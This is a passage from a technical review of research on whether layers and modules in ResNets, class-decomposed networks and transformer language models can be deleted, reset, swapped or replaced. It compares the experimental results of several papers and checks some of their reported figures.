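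Jastrzębski and colleagues also found blocks that do more than refine the representation. They built a ResNet of ten blocks whose feature maps all had the same size, so the only ordinary convolution on the main path came before the first block. The first few blocks changed the representation heavily, and the output of f was up to twice as large as its input. Deleting the first blocks was catastrophic, even though they had residual connections like all the others. In the standard ResNet-110, which has two more convolutions on its main path where the stages meet, no deletion was as harmful. A residual connection therefore makes a block dispensable only if the block has learned to make a small correction.

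If later blocks repeat similar refinements, one set of weights might work for several of them. Jastrzębski and colleagues trained a ResNet-110 in which all blocks from the fifth onwards in each stage shared their weights. It did badly at first, because repeating the same operation made the activations explode. Giving each repetition its own batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's values to a standard average and spread, eased the problem. The error on CIFAR-10 was then 6.62 per cent, compared with 6.99 for an ordinary 38-layer ResNet with about as many weights and 6.13 for the full ResNet-110, which has three times as many. This network learned with shared weights from the start, so the result doesn't show that one block could be copied over another in an ordinary trained network.

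They tried something closer to that by running the last block of a trained ResNet-110 for 20 extra steps, with its output scaled down. Accuracy on borderline test images, where a small change in probability would flip the prediction, rose from 43 to 53 per cent. There were only 51 such images on average, so the network classified about five more correctly. The loss on the whole test set increased.

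### What the two accounts predict

The deletion results fit the refinement view better than path counting. Deleting any block removes exactly half of the paths, so path counting doesn't explain why one block would matter more than another. If blocks refine an estimate, the first block of a stage should matter most, because the others depend on the estimate it makes. The blocks whose deletion Veit and colleagues could detect were the downsampling blocks, which begin the stages. The ten-block network also relied most on its early blocks, although the essential work extended over the first few.

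Reordering separates the accounts less well. Swapping two neighbouring blocks out of three changes only the paths that use both, which leaves six of the eight paths intact. If the two blocks have many others between them, little more than a quarter of the paths stay the same. Path counting therefore implies that swapping neighbours should do less harm than deleting a block, and that distant swaps should do more harm than either. Refinement also implies that distance matters, because early blocks make large corrections to a rough estimate and late blocks make small corrections to a good one. Both accounts therefore imply that error should rise smoothly after random swaps within a stage.

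Refinement also explains why stages look like modules. If all the blocks in a stage estimate the same features, their representations should be similar and should change abruptly at the next stage. Once the estimate has settled, the remaining blocks would have nearly identical representations until the stage ends. Four of Ren and colleagues' six modules end at a stage boundary, as this account predicts, but the other two, at blocks 4 to 8 and 38 to 50 of the ResNet-110, do not.

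If this is right, a semantic module in a ResNet results largely from the residual connections and the stages the designer chose. It can still help identify which blocks make the smallest corrections. But Nguyen and colleagues also found long runs of similar layers in networks without residual connections, so these connections can't be the only cause.

Designers have since begun to train for refinement instead of relying on it to emerge. *AnyDepth-DETR/-YOLO* (2026) describes object detectors that can run at several depths. In the detector with ResNet-style stages, the first half of the blocks in each stage is essential and the second half is optional. An added training objective keeps the optional blocks from shifting the features that later stages receive. The optional half of a stage can then be removed as a whole, but the network was trained to allow this, so we can infer little from it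 about an ordinary ResNet.

### Resetting a layer to random weights

Deleting a layer removes both what it has learned and the operation it performs. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) separated the two by keeping the layer and discarding its training. In one test they reset a layer's weights to the random values they had before training, and in the other they drew new random values. They did not retrain the network after either change.

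On CIFAR-10, restoring the initial weights of a VGG network's early layers hurt its performance, but restoring those of its later layers did little harm. This seems to conflict with Veit and colleagues' finding that a VGG network fails if any layer is removed. The two results are compatible if the later layers need to transform their input in some way but don't need to have learned much. The rest of the network trained alongside those initial weights and may have adapted to them. A small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits supports this explanation. Its later layers worked with their initial random weights, but new random weights in any layer reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

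In ResNets, the sensitive layers were spread through the network instead of concentrated near the input. Zhang and colleagues suggest viewing each stage as a small network with its sensitive layers near the start. This view agrees with the refinement account. Blocks that tolerated being reset to their initial weights also tolerated new random ones, probably because the residual connection carries a much larger signal than the block adds.

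How well a network tolerated resetting also depended on its depth and task. Zhang and colleagues reset one block at a time, excluding the first block of each stage, and averaged the resulting errors. On ImageNet, the error rose from 34.74 to 38.54 per cent for a ResNet-50, but only from 31.74 to 32.42 per cent for a ResNet-152. On CIFAR-10, the increases were 1.37 and 0.20 percentage points, respectively. All these networks have residual connections, so how dispensable a block is doesn't depend on the connections alone, but also on how much spare depth the network has for its task.

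Layers that were robust to being reset individually were generally not robust to being reset together. In a ResNet-152 trained on CIFAR-10, resetting all of the individually robust layers at once did great damage, but about half of the layers could be reset together if they were chosen more carefully. In smaller experiments, resetting every other layer worked better than resetting a continuous run. This is a reason for caution about emptying a module, because a module is by definition a continuous run of layers.

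Zhang and colleagues also trained ResNets from scratch with only the first block of each stage. On CIFAR-10, these networks had an error of 9.23 per cent, close to the full ResNet-152's 8.54 per cent. On ImageNet, the error was 41.50 per cent, compared with 31.74 per cent for the full network. Together, the extra blocks contribute much more on the harder task, even though each seems nearly dispensable when tested alone.

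Most of these networks had no batch normalisation, which made them less accurate than usual. A ResNet-152 with both batch normalisation and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) had an ImageNet error of 22.6 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also checked networks trained this way and found that the contrast between sensitive and robust layers remained pronounced.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has moved from counting paths to measuring what they contribute. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, multiply each block's output by a scale λ and expand the result:

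output = z + λ Σ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σ F′ⱼ(z)Fᵢ(z) + terms in λ³ and above

Here z is the input to the blocks, Fᵢ is the function inside block i, and F′ⱼ describes how block j responds to a small change in its input. The second sum covers every pair in which i comes before j. The λ term resembles an ensemble, since every block works on the same input and the network adds the results. Dherin and Munn say the analogy is inexact because the paths share weights. The λ² term also differs from the path picture, in which the blocks are simply applied one after the other.

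When λ is small, the expansion explains the lesion results well without assuming that the network has modules. Deleting a block removes one term from the sum of order λ. Swapping two neighbouring blocks changes only terms of order λ² and higher, so it should do even less harm than deletion.

Whether real networks have such small updates is a separate question. In *Do ResNets Route?*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) took two ResNets trained on ImageNet and switched their blocks on and off in every possible combination. This gave 256 versions of ResNet-18, which has 8 blocks, and 65,536 versions of ResNet-34, which has 16. The average output of all 256 ResNet-18 versions matched the full network's prediction for only 0.6 per cent of images.

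That result rules out the idea that a ResNet averages its smaller versions, but it doesn't refute the path argument. In the toy network with blocks A and B, the four versions produce 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.32. Their average is 1.155, but the full network produces 1.32, which is exactly the sum of its four paths. The average is different because the versions share paths, so averaging them counts some paths more often than others.

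Yan and colleagues therefore isolate what each group of blocks adds beyond the contributions of its smaller subgroups. For A and B together, this is 1.32 − 1.1 − 1.2 + 1 = 0.02, which is the contribution of the path through both. In the real networks, the total squared size of these joint contributions was largest for groups of five blocks in ResNet-18 and ten in ResNet-34. Groups of up to three blocks accounted for only about 14 per cent of the total in ResNet-18. They conclude that short paths do not dominate what a trained ResNet computes.

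Some of that pattern comes from how contributions are calculated. The contribution of a group of k blocks combines 2ᵏ outputs with alternating signs, so irregularities in the outputs accumulate in larger groups. If the outputs were unrelated random numbers, the average group size, weighted by squared contribution, would be 5.33 for ResNet-18 and 10.67 for ResNet-34. Yan and colleagues measured 5.00 and 9.89. These are only slightly below the random values, so they are weak evidence for elaborate cooperation between blocks.

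A simpler measurement in the same work is harder to dismiss, and it shows that the blocks' combined output is more than a minor correction. When the team scaled down the output of every block in ResNet-18 by 5 per cent, 6 per cent of the predictions changed. At 20 per cent, more than a quarter changed, and at 50 per cent nearly all did. However, these are shallow networks on a demanding dataset, a setting in which Zhang and colleagues had also found many sensitive blocks. Nobody can run all 2⁵⁴ combinations of blocks in the much deeper ResNet-110.

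Fischer and Pitts (2026), in *The Effective Depth Paradox*, compare average path length with the number of layers as measures of depth in eight image networks trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy correlated at 0.93 with average path length and 0.94 with the number of layers. They acknowledge that the correlations are too close, and the networks too few, to tell which measure is better.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways a language model might use its depth. Successive layers might build increasingly abstract features, or they might take small steps along a smooth path. The third possibility, and the only one that is an ensemble in the usual sense, is that each layer makes a noisy attempt at the same transformation, so that the layers' errors partly cancel.

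In Pythia-410m, a small open language model, the middle layers all changed the internal representation of a token (a word or part of a word) by similarly small amounts, for 99.6 per cent of tokens. In deeper models of the same family, each layer changed it less. This is evidence against the idea that every layer adds a new level of abstraction. The changes made by consecutive layers also pointed in nearly unrelated directions, which would be strange if the layers were moving the representation along a smooth path.

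Liu and colleagues then estimated how the loss depends on depth, using about 200 data points from earlier language models. The part of the loss due to limited depth fell as depth to the power −1.2 ± 0.3. Averaging independent errors should give a power of −1. In small residual networks they trained to imitate a smooth process, the power approached −3 once training was complete. They conclude that averaging is the likelier explanation, but say they can't exclude other mechanisms with the same effect.

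The cause of averaging is still unsettled. Liu and colleagues suggest that residual connections may favour it, while *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) attributes it to attention, the operation by which a language model combines information from different tokens. Attention can't be necessary, since the small networks Liu's team trained had no attention and still showed averaging when the process they imitated was irregular.

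Liu and colleagues still allow for modules. In Pythia-12b, a larger model, they corrupted the name "Space Needle" in a prompt about the tower's location and then restored the original representation at one position and layer at a time. Restoring a layer in either of two groups made the correct answer, Seattle, more likely. The earlier group appeared to retrieve facts about the tower, and the later one to pick out the city. Liu and colleagues propose that layers average their errors within such groups, while different groups do different work. Layers inside a group would then be dispensable because they share a task, which residual connections would make possible.

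## The view that modules follow classes or neurons, not depth

The two views described so far disagree about why a layer might be dispensable, but both treat the whole layer as the unit. Other researchers think a useful module would instead contain a few neurons from every layer. Recognising a truck may take edge detectors in early layers and wheel detectors in later ones, and the same edge detectors also help to recognise ships. If each function is spread over many layers and each layer serves many functions, no group of consecutive layers has a single function that an engineer could repair or remove.

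### One module for each class

In *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, Pan and Rajan (2020) divide a ten-class network into ten class modules, each of which only decides whether an image belongs to its own class. They want to make networks easier to maintain. For example, if a classifier recognises every handwritten digit well except 5, the aim is to replace the part that recognises 5 with a better one from another network instead of retraining the whole network.

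To make the module for 0, they first run up to 1,000 training images of 0 through the network. Whenever a neuron's value is zero or below, they delete its connections, because ReLU would set the value to zero. They keep only the connections that these images have in common, and stop deleting when no more than a tenth of the connections to the output layer remain. The resulting network classifies every image as a 0, because it has lost the connections it needs to recognise anything else.

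The second step runs images of the other nine digits through the original network and restores connections of the neurons that those images activate. The third step merges the nine other outputs into one "not 0" output, whose incoming weights are averages of the original weights. In a classifier for 0, 1 and 2, a neuron with a weight of −0.3 to the output for 1 and 0.5 to the output for 2 would get a weight of 0.1 to "not 0". Pan and Rajan also merge neurons in the last hidden layer that contribute only to the other digits.

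All ten modules run side by side to classify an image. If exactly one accepts the image, the system outputs that module's class. If several accept it, or none does, the system picks the class with the highest probability. Nothing needs retraining, but the system runs ten networks instead of one.

Pan and Rajan tested this on 16 small fully connected networks, with one to four hidden layers of 49 neurons each, trained on digits, letters, Japanese characters or pictures of clothing. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.01 percentage points, or 0.24 points excluding the largest gain of 3.45 points. The largest loss was 2.14 points, but 13 of the 16 networks changed by less than 0.2 points.

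The second step was difficult, and some versions of it failed. In one version, the modules shared almost no weights in 14 of the 16 networks, and none of those 14 exceeded 23.17 per cent accuracy. In the other two networks, the modules still overlapped heavily, and accuracy was 96.27 and 83.84 per cent. Another version kept the overlap but still lost 44.15 points of accuracy on average, so overlap alone isn't enough. In the version Pan and Rajan finally chose, the modules had an average overlap of about 0.55, where 0 means nothing in common and 1 means identical.

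Some overlap is unavoidable, because a module that recognises the digit 0 must respond to the features of a 6 to reject it. Still, the overlap weakens the comparison with software modules. As this view holds, the parts that recognise each class run across the layers, but in an ordinary trained network they are far from separate.

### Moving a class module to another network

Two modules from the same network can form a smaller classifier, for example one that only distinguishes 0 from 1. These pairs were on average 0.03 points more accurate than networks Pan and Rajan trained from scratch for the same two classes.

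Combining modules from different networks worked less well. Pairs of one digit and one letter were 5.36 points less accurate than newly trained networks, and pairs of one digit and one Japanese character were 8.28 points less accurate. The modules for the digit 1 and the letter I together reached 57.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 96.3 per cent for a newly trained network. The module for 1 had been trained to reject the other digits, but not the letter I.

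Pan and Rajan also tried the repair that motivated the method. They trained a digit classifier with only 500 images of 5, compared with 6,000 of every other digit, and replaced its module for 5 with one from a better network. Accuracy rose from 96.82 to 98.66 per cent. Substitution worked less well as a general upgrade. When they took modules from networks with four hidden layers and put them into systems built from networks with one, accuracy improved in only 10 of 40 cases and fell by 0.76 points on average.

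Convolutional networks need a different first step, because deleting a filter's weights would switch it off at every position in the image. In *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021), Pan and Rajan leave the filters intact and list, for each class, the positions in each feature map that stay inactive on every image of that class. They applied this to ResNets with 20, 32 and 56 layers. Accuracy fell by 1.77 points on average, with losses ranging from 0.1 to 6.7. Some of the original networks were weak, and the best one for 200 classes of ImageNet was right only 33.2 per cent of the time.

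Pairing classes from CIFAR-10 with classes from CIFAR-100 again caused the problem of unfamiliar classes, with an average loss of 12.06 points. Pan and Rajan reduced the loss to 7.63 points by running images of the other class through each module and removing the neurons that responded to them. This avoids training a new network, but it adapts the modules to new data, so it doesn't test unchanged modules.

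### Training the classes apart

Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, attribute the overlap to ordinary training, which leaves many neurons serving several classes. Any method that divides a network after training therefore produces modules that overlap. They also criticise an earlier method, MwT, which learns masks during training to separate the classes. In their tests, MwT took 79 per cent longer than ordinary training. It also separates only the convolutional layers, so every module gets a full copy of the fully connected layers.

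Their alternative, MODA, adds three terms to the loss that training minimises. With the weightings they chose, it comes to

L = classification loss + (1 − S_within) + S_between + 0.3A

S_within is the average cosine similarity between a layer's activations for two images of the same class, and S_between is the same for two images of different classes. A is the average sum of the activations for an image. All three are averaged over the layers.

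Suppose a layer has three neurons, whose activations are (3, 0, 1) for one cat, (2, 0, 1) for another and (0, 2, 1) for a dog. The cats have a similarity of 0.99, so the first term is already nearly satisfied. The first cat and the dog have a similarity of 0.14, entirely because both activate the third neuron. The second term pushes the network to silence that neuron for cats or for dogs, and the third term discourages weak activations that contribute little.

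After training, a neuron joins the module for a class if it is active on at least 90 per cent of that class's training images. A neuron that meets this threshold for several classes joins several modules. To combine modules from the same network, an engineer merges them layer by layer and includes each shared neuron only once, which produces a single smaller network.

With MODA, each module of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 contained 2.7 per cent of the network's weights on average, and two modules shared 1.4 per cent of the weights. Ngo and colleagues combined modules for two to ten classes without retraining and reached an average accuracy of 94.5 per cent, compared with 95.2 per cent for an ordinarily trained VGG-16. GradSplitter, which divides a network after training, reached 94.7 per cent, but its modules were more than 20 times larger. On CIFAR-100, GradSplitter's accuracy fell to 47.3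 per cent, while MODA matched the ordinary network at 78.2 per cent. MwT was designed to be retrained after its modules are combined, but it was not retrained here and reached only 47.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 6.8 per cent on CIFAR-100.

The method requires a special training run, which took a third longer than usual. Test accuracy before the division averaged 83.7 per cent, compared with 83.9 for ordinary training, although a ResNet-18 lost 2.4 points on CIFAR-10.

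The small modules did not carry over to larger images. For two sets of 100 ImageNet classes, one made up entirely of dog breeds, each module of a ResNet-18 contained 98 to 99 per cent of the network's weights. Combining such modules preserves accuracy because each is almost the whole network. VGG-16 modules contained only 8 to 9 per cent, but the convolutional layers hold only about 11 per cent of that network's weights. The modules could therefore share most of the convolutional layers and be small because they leave out most of the fully connected weights.

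Even on CIFAR-10, the overlap between class modules depended on depth. In VGG-16, two class modules shared more than 99 per cent of the weights in each of the first three convolutional layers, but less than 0.15 per cent in the last three. MODA penalises sharing between classes in every layer, yet the early layers remained shared. This is strong evidence that dividing a network by class makes sense mainly in its later layers.

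Ngo and colleagues also used modules from VGG-16 and ResNet-18 to handle the corresponding class in a much weaker network, which raised accuracy on that class by 12.04 points on average. Combining modules from one network had needed no retraining, but here the team had to train a small extra layer because the stronger and weaker networks' logits were on different scales.

### Choosing neurons instead of layers

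Zhou and colleagues object to *DeepArc* because it keeps or removes a layer as a whole, even if only some of its neurons matter. Small networks rarely have near-duplicate layers but may have many unnecessary neurons.

Their method scores how much each neuron contributes to each class, using, for example, its average activation or how much a small change in it affects the output. For each class and layer, it adds neurons, highest score first, until they give nearly the same pattern of similarities between images as the full layer. It measures this match with the score that *DeepArc* uses to compare two layers. Zhou and colleagues then combine the selections for all classes and call these neurons critical. If ten classes each needed a different tenth of a layer, every neuron in it would be critical.

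A preliminary experiment supports the decision to score each class separately. When Zhou and colleagues silenced the 10 per cent of a VGG-16's neurons that scored highest over the whole dataset, accuracy fell to 25.78 per cent. When they chose the top 10 per cent separately for each class, accuracy on that class fell to 0.30 per cent. The most important neurons therefore differ from class to class. However, the experiment doesn't show that these neurons serve only one class, because the researchers measured accuracy only on the class the neurons were chosen for.

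The clearest comparison with *DeepArc* is on ResNet-101. Silencing neurons that held 10.56 per cent of its parameters lowered accuracy by only 1.54 points, whereas removing near-duplicate layers with about as many parameters left it at 84.77 per cent. For AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues had to lower the similarity threshold to 0.95 before the layer-based method removed anything. It then removed a fully connected layer with 87.97 per cent of the parameters, and accuracy fell to 10.94 per cent. Silencing neurons with half of the parameters lowered accuracy by 0.38 points. The AlexNet comparison is less fair because the amounts removed are so different, but the layer-based method could not have removed less, since it deletes whole layers.

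Selecting neurons rather than layers also worked better when a network had to learn five new classes without forgetting five old ones, a test in which training only the redundant layers had failed. Zhou and colleagues froze the critical neurons and trained the rest. ResNet-101 then classified 97.12 per cent of the old images and 82.52 per cent of the new ones correctly. Much of this advantage may come from how they ran the test. The network used only its frozen parameters for old classes, which the new training could not affect, and the other parameters for new classes. Someone therefore has to know whether an image belongs to an old or a new class before the network classifies it. Zhou and colleagues don't describe a similar arrangement for the layer-based method.

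### Do such groups arise in ordinary training?

Class modules and critical neurons depend on labels that a researcher supplies. Another approach uses only the weights. It treats neurons as points in a graph, joined by connections of different strengths, and searches for groups with strong connections within them and weak connections between them. Neurons in the same layer of a simple feed-forward network aren't directly connected, so any such group has to span at least two layers.

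*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) measures the quality of a division by its normalised cut, or n-cut. In the form that *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses,

n-cut = ½ Σ W(group, rest) / vol(group)

where W is the total strength of the connections leaving a group, and vol adds up the connection strengths of all its neurons, counting internal connections twice. Suppose two groups each have internal connections with a total strength of 4, and the connections between them total 1. Each group has a volume of 9, so the n-cut is ½(1/9 + 1/9), or 0.11. For two equal groups chosen without regard to the connections, it would be about 0.5.

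Pruning, which removes weak connections, and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, can both encourage such groups. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI, 2021) reports that its researchers Daniel Filan, Stephen Casper and their co-authors compared trained networks with random networks that had the same distribution of weights. They matched the weights because a few very strong ones could otherwise produce a low n-cut by themselves. Under many conditions, networks trained with pruning and dropout were significantly more clusterable than the random networks, as were convolutional networks trained on ImageNet.

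Strong connections inside a group don't prove that the group has a function of its own. In a follow-up paper, *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022) also tested for specialisation and found that image classifiers are often both highly clusterable and locally specialised.

In *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, however, Golechha et al. (2024) found pretrained models "highly unclusterable". The two findings may be compatible, because a network with an n-cut of 0.45 could be reliably more clustered than a random one and still be impossible to divide into parts that work independently. Golechha et al. needed clusters they could study separately, and obtained them by penalising interaction between clusters during training. The resulting clusters contained different, smaller circuits for the CIFAR-10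 classes. Sun and Guyon similarly describe systems of several parallel modules in which ordinary end-to-end training was not enough to make the modules specialise well.

### What this means for swapping layers

Substituting a class module differs from replacing or interchanging layers, although Pan and Rajan also call it replacement. Their modules run in parallel, and the system combines them only by comparing their outputs. A module with four hidden layers can therefore join modules with one without giving any other module an unfamiliar input. If block 12 of a ResNet replaces block 13, by contrast, every later block receives an altered signal. The successes and failures of class modules are therefore not evidence for or against the interchangeability of layers within a network.

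This view suggests that experiments that test layer modules by deleting layers should report accuracy for each class. If classes depend on different neurons, deleting a layer could sharply lower accuracy on one class and barely affect the others. With ten equally common classes, a fall from 95 to 65 per cent on one class lowers overall accuracy by only three points if the others are unchanged.

Supporters of layer modules can reply that they want to know which steps of the computation are redundant, whereas a class module shows which neurons one output needs. A network could have both kinds of redundancy, and the retraining experiments by Zhou and colleagues suggest that it does. They compared three options for retraining on adversarial images: retraining the layers that *DeepArc* selects, the critical neurons, or only the critical neurons inside those layers. The table gives the percentage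 of parameters that each option retrained. The last column is the product of the first two percentages, which is the overlap to expect if the two selections were unrelated.

| Network and dataset | Selected layers | Critical neurons | Both | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 75.0 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 20.1 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 75.0 | 49.3 | 40.3 | 36.9 |
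| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.2 | 34.0 | 33.2 | 33.7 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 67.6 | 87.4 | 60.4 | 59.1 |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 56.3 | 86.4 | 47.3 | 48.6 |
| VGG-19, ten ImageNet classes | 95.8 | 85.2 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

Combining the selections left the fewest parameters to retrain in every case, and accuracy on the adversarial images was still at least 97.9 per cent. The measured overlap is close to the expected overlap, so the two methods seem to find largely different redundancy. In AlexNet, nearly all the savings came from leaving out neurons. In ResNet-101, the deepest of these networks, leaving out layers saved about three times as much as leaving out neurons.

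## Whether deleting, replacing and reordering layers test the same thing

If a module contains near-duplicate layers, deleting one of them, replacing one with a copy of another, or swapping two should have little effect. These changes are hard to compare in image networks, because many of the layers don't fit into each other's positions. A transformer's layers all have the same shape, so any layer can run in any position.

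A transformer block first uses attention to add information from other tokens to each token's representation. It then passes each representation separately through a small fully connected network, the MLP, and adds the result. Both additions are residual connections, so the whole block still turns its input h into h + f(h).

### Rearranging the middle of a language model

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) skipped one layer or switched two neighbouring layers in Llama2-7B, an open language model with 32 layers, without retraining it. This did little damage, except among the first and last few layers. They also measured the cosine similarity between the representations at every pair of layers, which suggested three groups: a few layers at the beginning, a large middle group, and one or two layers at the end. By this measure, the middle group is one very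 large semantic module.

They then changed longer and longer spans of the middle layers and scored the model on five benchmarks. Replacing every layer in the span with a copy of the centre layer did by far the most damage and soon reduced the model to guessing. Skipping the span did less damage, and running its layers in parallel on the same input and averaging their outputs did less than skipping. Reversing the order of the layers did less damage still, and a random order did the least. Sun and colleagues point out that a random order keeps some layers in their original sequence, whereas a reversed order is the exact opposite of the one in training.

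The middle layers are therefore not duplicates, despite their similar representations. If they were, repeating one would have been harmless. Sun and colleagues found that repetition made the representations drift away from their usual values, and that their variance exploded in the last two layers. Simple geometry may explain this. Suppose nine layers each add a correction of length 1. If the corrections are at right angles to one another, as those of consecutive layers in Pythia-410m nearly are, their sum has a length of 3. Nine copies of the same correction add up to a length of 9. A repeated layer's correction changes with its input, but the total can still become far too large for the layers that follow.

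A similar calculation affects the parallel test. If M layers each output h + f(h), averaging the outputs divides every layer's correction by M, so most of the span's effect is lost. Feeding the average back through the same layers several times should restore it. Sun and colleagues did this with three passes and got the best results of all their variants. The best number of passes was roughly proportional to M, except when they ran nearly all the layers in parallel. They suggest that some layers contribute only after others have made their corrections, but the division by M would produce the same pattern.

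The effect of order depended on the task. Most of the changes hurt performance on math word problems and science questions more than on tests of common sense, and an average over benchmarks can hide such failures. In one example, the parallel model set up the right sums for a shopping problem but calculated 3 × 16.50 as 50.50.

The effect also depended on the model. Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama2-7B, but Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to reordering. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) reports a larger effect in models that make predictions from tables of data. Across 60 datasets, shuffling the layers lowered mean accuracy from 80.6 to 65.0 per cent, and reversing them lowered it to 68.2. The reversal included the first and last layers, which Sun and colleagues had left in place, so the two results don't directly conflict.

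### Deleting and swapping neighbours

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer and swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, one change at a time, in four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models. They then compared the predictions on a million tokens of text. When the change was away from the ends of the network, the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original prediction accuracy.

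Swapping layers 3 and 4 changes the order 1-2-3-4-5 to 1-2-4-3-5, while deleting layer 3 gives 1-2-4-5. The only difference between the two results is whether layer 3 runs one position late or doesn't run at all. In the middle of every model tested, the swap did less harm than the deletion, so a middle layer is still useful when it runs in the wrong place.

The first layer was an exception, because deleting or swapping it left the model almost unable to predict the next token. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in Pythia but not in GPT-2. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also found that the first layer was crucial and that deleting any other layer had a nearly imperceptible effect.

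Lad and colleagues propose that a language model works in four "stages of inference", which, unlike the stages of a ResNet, are not set by a designer. In their account, early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names, and the next layers build up features of the text. From about halfway, layers turn those features into candidates for the next token, and the last few suppress unlikely candidates. Their evidence includes the findings that early layers attend mostly to nearby tokens, and that neurons promoting particular predictions appear around the midpoint and are most common about 85 per cent of the way through. They describe the evidence as tentative and the boundaries between stages as fuzzy.

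The researchers also swapped two layers and checked whether each MLP's output was closer to its own original output or to that of the layer whose position it had taken. In the first half of Pythia-1.4B, when an MLP was moved one position earlier, its output was closer to that of the layer it displaced. In the second half, MLPs produced much the same output as before the swap, and this output was nearly unrelated to that of their neighbours. These later layers seem to do different jobs whose order hardly matters. An engineer could probably swap them safely but could not replace one with a copy of another.

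### Measuring replacement and interchange separately

Garcia measures that difference directly in *No Free Swap*, a preprint by a single author. The measurements use KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q over the next token y:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y))

It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as Q gives less probability to tokens that P considers likely. Let P be the intact model's distribution, P(i←j) the distribution after layer j's weights overwrite layer i's, and P(i↔j) the distribution after the two layers swap positions. With E as the average over a set of prompts, the two distances are

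replacement distance = max( E[KL(P ‖ P(i←j))], E[KL(P ‖ P(j←i))] )

interchange distance = E[KL(P ‖ P(i↔j))]

In the toy network where layer A multiplies the margin by 1.1 and layer B multiplies it by 1.2, replacing B with a copy of A gives a KL divergence of 0.0010, and replacing A with a copy of B gives 0.0012. The replacement distance is the larger of these, 0.0012. The interchange distance is zero because the order of multiplication makes no difference.

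Taking the worse of the two directions makes replacement look harder and so widens the gap between the tests, although Garcia calls this choice conservative. For Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer language model, the average replacement distance was 1.13 for the worse direction and 0.75 for the mean of both. The choice hardly affected the ranking of pairs, and its effect on the distance is too small to explain the several-fold gaps that Garcia reports.

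In GPT-2-Medium, replacement and interchange gave similar distances for neighbouring layers. The model has 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23, which form 276 pairs. Using 100 prompts, Garcia found 18 pairs with a replacement distance below 0.05 and 98 below 0.10. The closest pair, layers 4 and 5, scored 0.036. Nine of the ten closest pairs lay within layers 4 to 8, and a looser group extended from layer 3 to layer 12.

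Some of these figures need checking. Garcia puts every pair that includes layer 0 or layer 23 above 2.0, but also reports that all 23 neighbouring pairs except layers 0 and 1 are below 0.10. The pair of layers 22 and 23 can't be both above 2.0 and below 0.10. For layers 4 and 5, the same table gives 0.036 for the worse direction and 0.001 for the average of the two. The average of two non-negative numbers can't be less than half of the larger one, so it should be at least 0.018.

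The two tests disagreed much more in Qwen3-8B. Among 102 pairs of layers up to three positions apart, 18 had an interchange distance below 0.10, but none had a replacement distance that low. They also favoured different parts of the network:

| Model | Number of layers | Closest pair by replacement | Closest pair by interchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 11 and 13 | 19 and 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 11 and 12 | 25 and 26 |
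| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 15 and 17 | 25 and 26 |

In all three models, the layers that could best replace each other were near or before the middle, while those that could best swap places were well past it. We would expect this from Lad and colleagues' measurements, at least for Pythia-1.4B, the only one of the three they studied.

### Choosing which layers to remove

Garcia then used the distances to decide which layers to delete, and measured the change in perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 12 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely ones. Qwen3-8B started at 12.09. The table gives the percentage increase in perplexity for several ways of choosing layers, before any retraining. In a separate test, retraining recovered 60 per cent of the damage from removing one layer and 48 per cent from removing three.

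| Layers removed | Interchange | Replacement | CKA | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 11.2 | 9.6 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 31.9 | 19.5 | not given |
| 3 | 10.2 | 48.1 | 24.3 | 17.2 |
| 5 | 45.4 | 116.5 | not given | not given |

Interchange seems to be by far the best guide to which layers can be removed. CKA did worse than a random choice, so similar representations should not be treated as proof that a layer is dispensable. For three and five layers, the interchange figures come from a version restricted to layers 15 to 21. Spreading the removals across the network worsened performance by 15.3 per cent for three layers and 55.1 per cent for five, still much less than removing the layers chosen by the replacement test.

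However, the layers removed don't match the published distances. Garcia's rule scores each layer by its distance to its closest partner and removes the layer with the lowest score first. The interchange test should therefore have selected layer 25 or 26, the pair with the lowest interchange distance, but it selected layer 17. The replacement test selected layer 32 when it should have selected layer 15 or 17. If it had selected layer 17, the two tests would have tied at 2.5 per cent.

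A second result casts doubt on the comparison. Across the pairs in Qwen3-8B, the replacement distance predicted the harm from removing a layer better than the interchange distance, with rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.62. In GPT-2-Medium, the correlation for replacement was −0.23. This means that removing a layer tended to do more harm when the distance was smaller, although Garcia takes it as a sign that pairs with small distances can be removed with little harm.

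In Llama-3.1-8B, the first layers removed do follow from the distances, and the two tests performed about equally well. Removing one, three and five layers raised perplexity by 9.2, 40.3 and 85.0 per cent with interchange, and by 9.2, 39.1 and 84.7 per cent with replacement. The tests chose different layers, though. For three removals, interchange selected layers 24 to 26 and replacement selected layers 9 to 11. Removing three layers at random raised perplexity by 40.4 per cent, so neither test helped much at that point, but both beat random choice at one and five layers. SLEB, a pruning method that rescores the remaining layers after each removal, did better, with increases of 28.3 per cent for three layers and 57.2 per cent for five.

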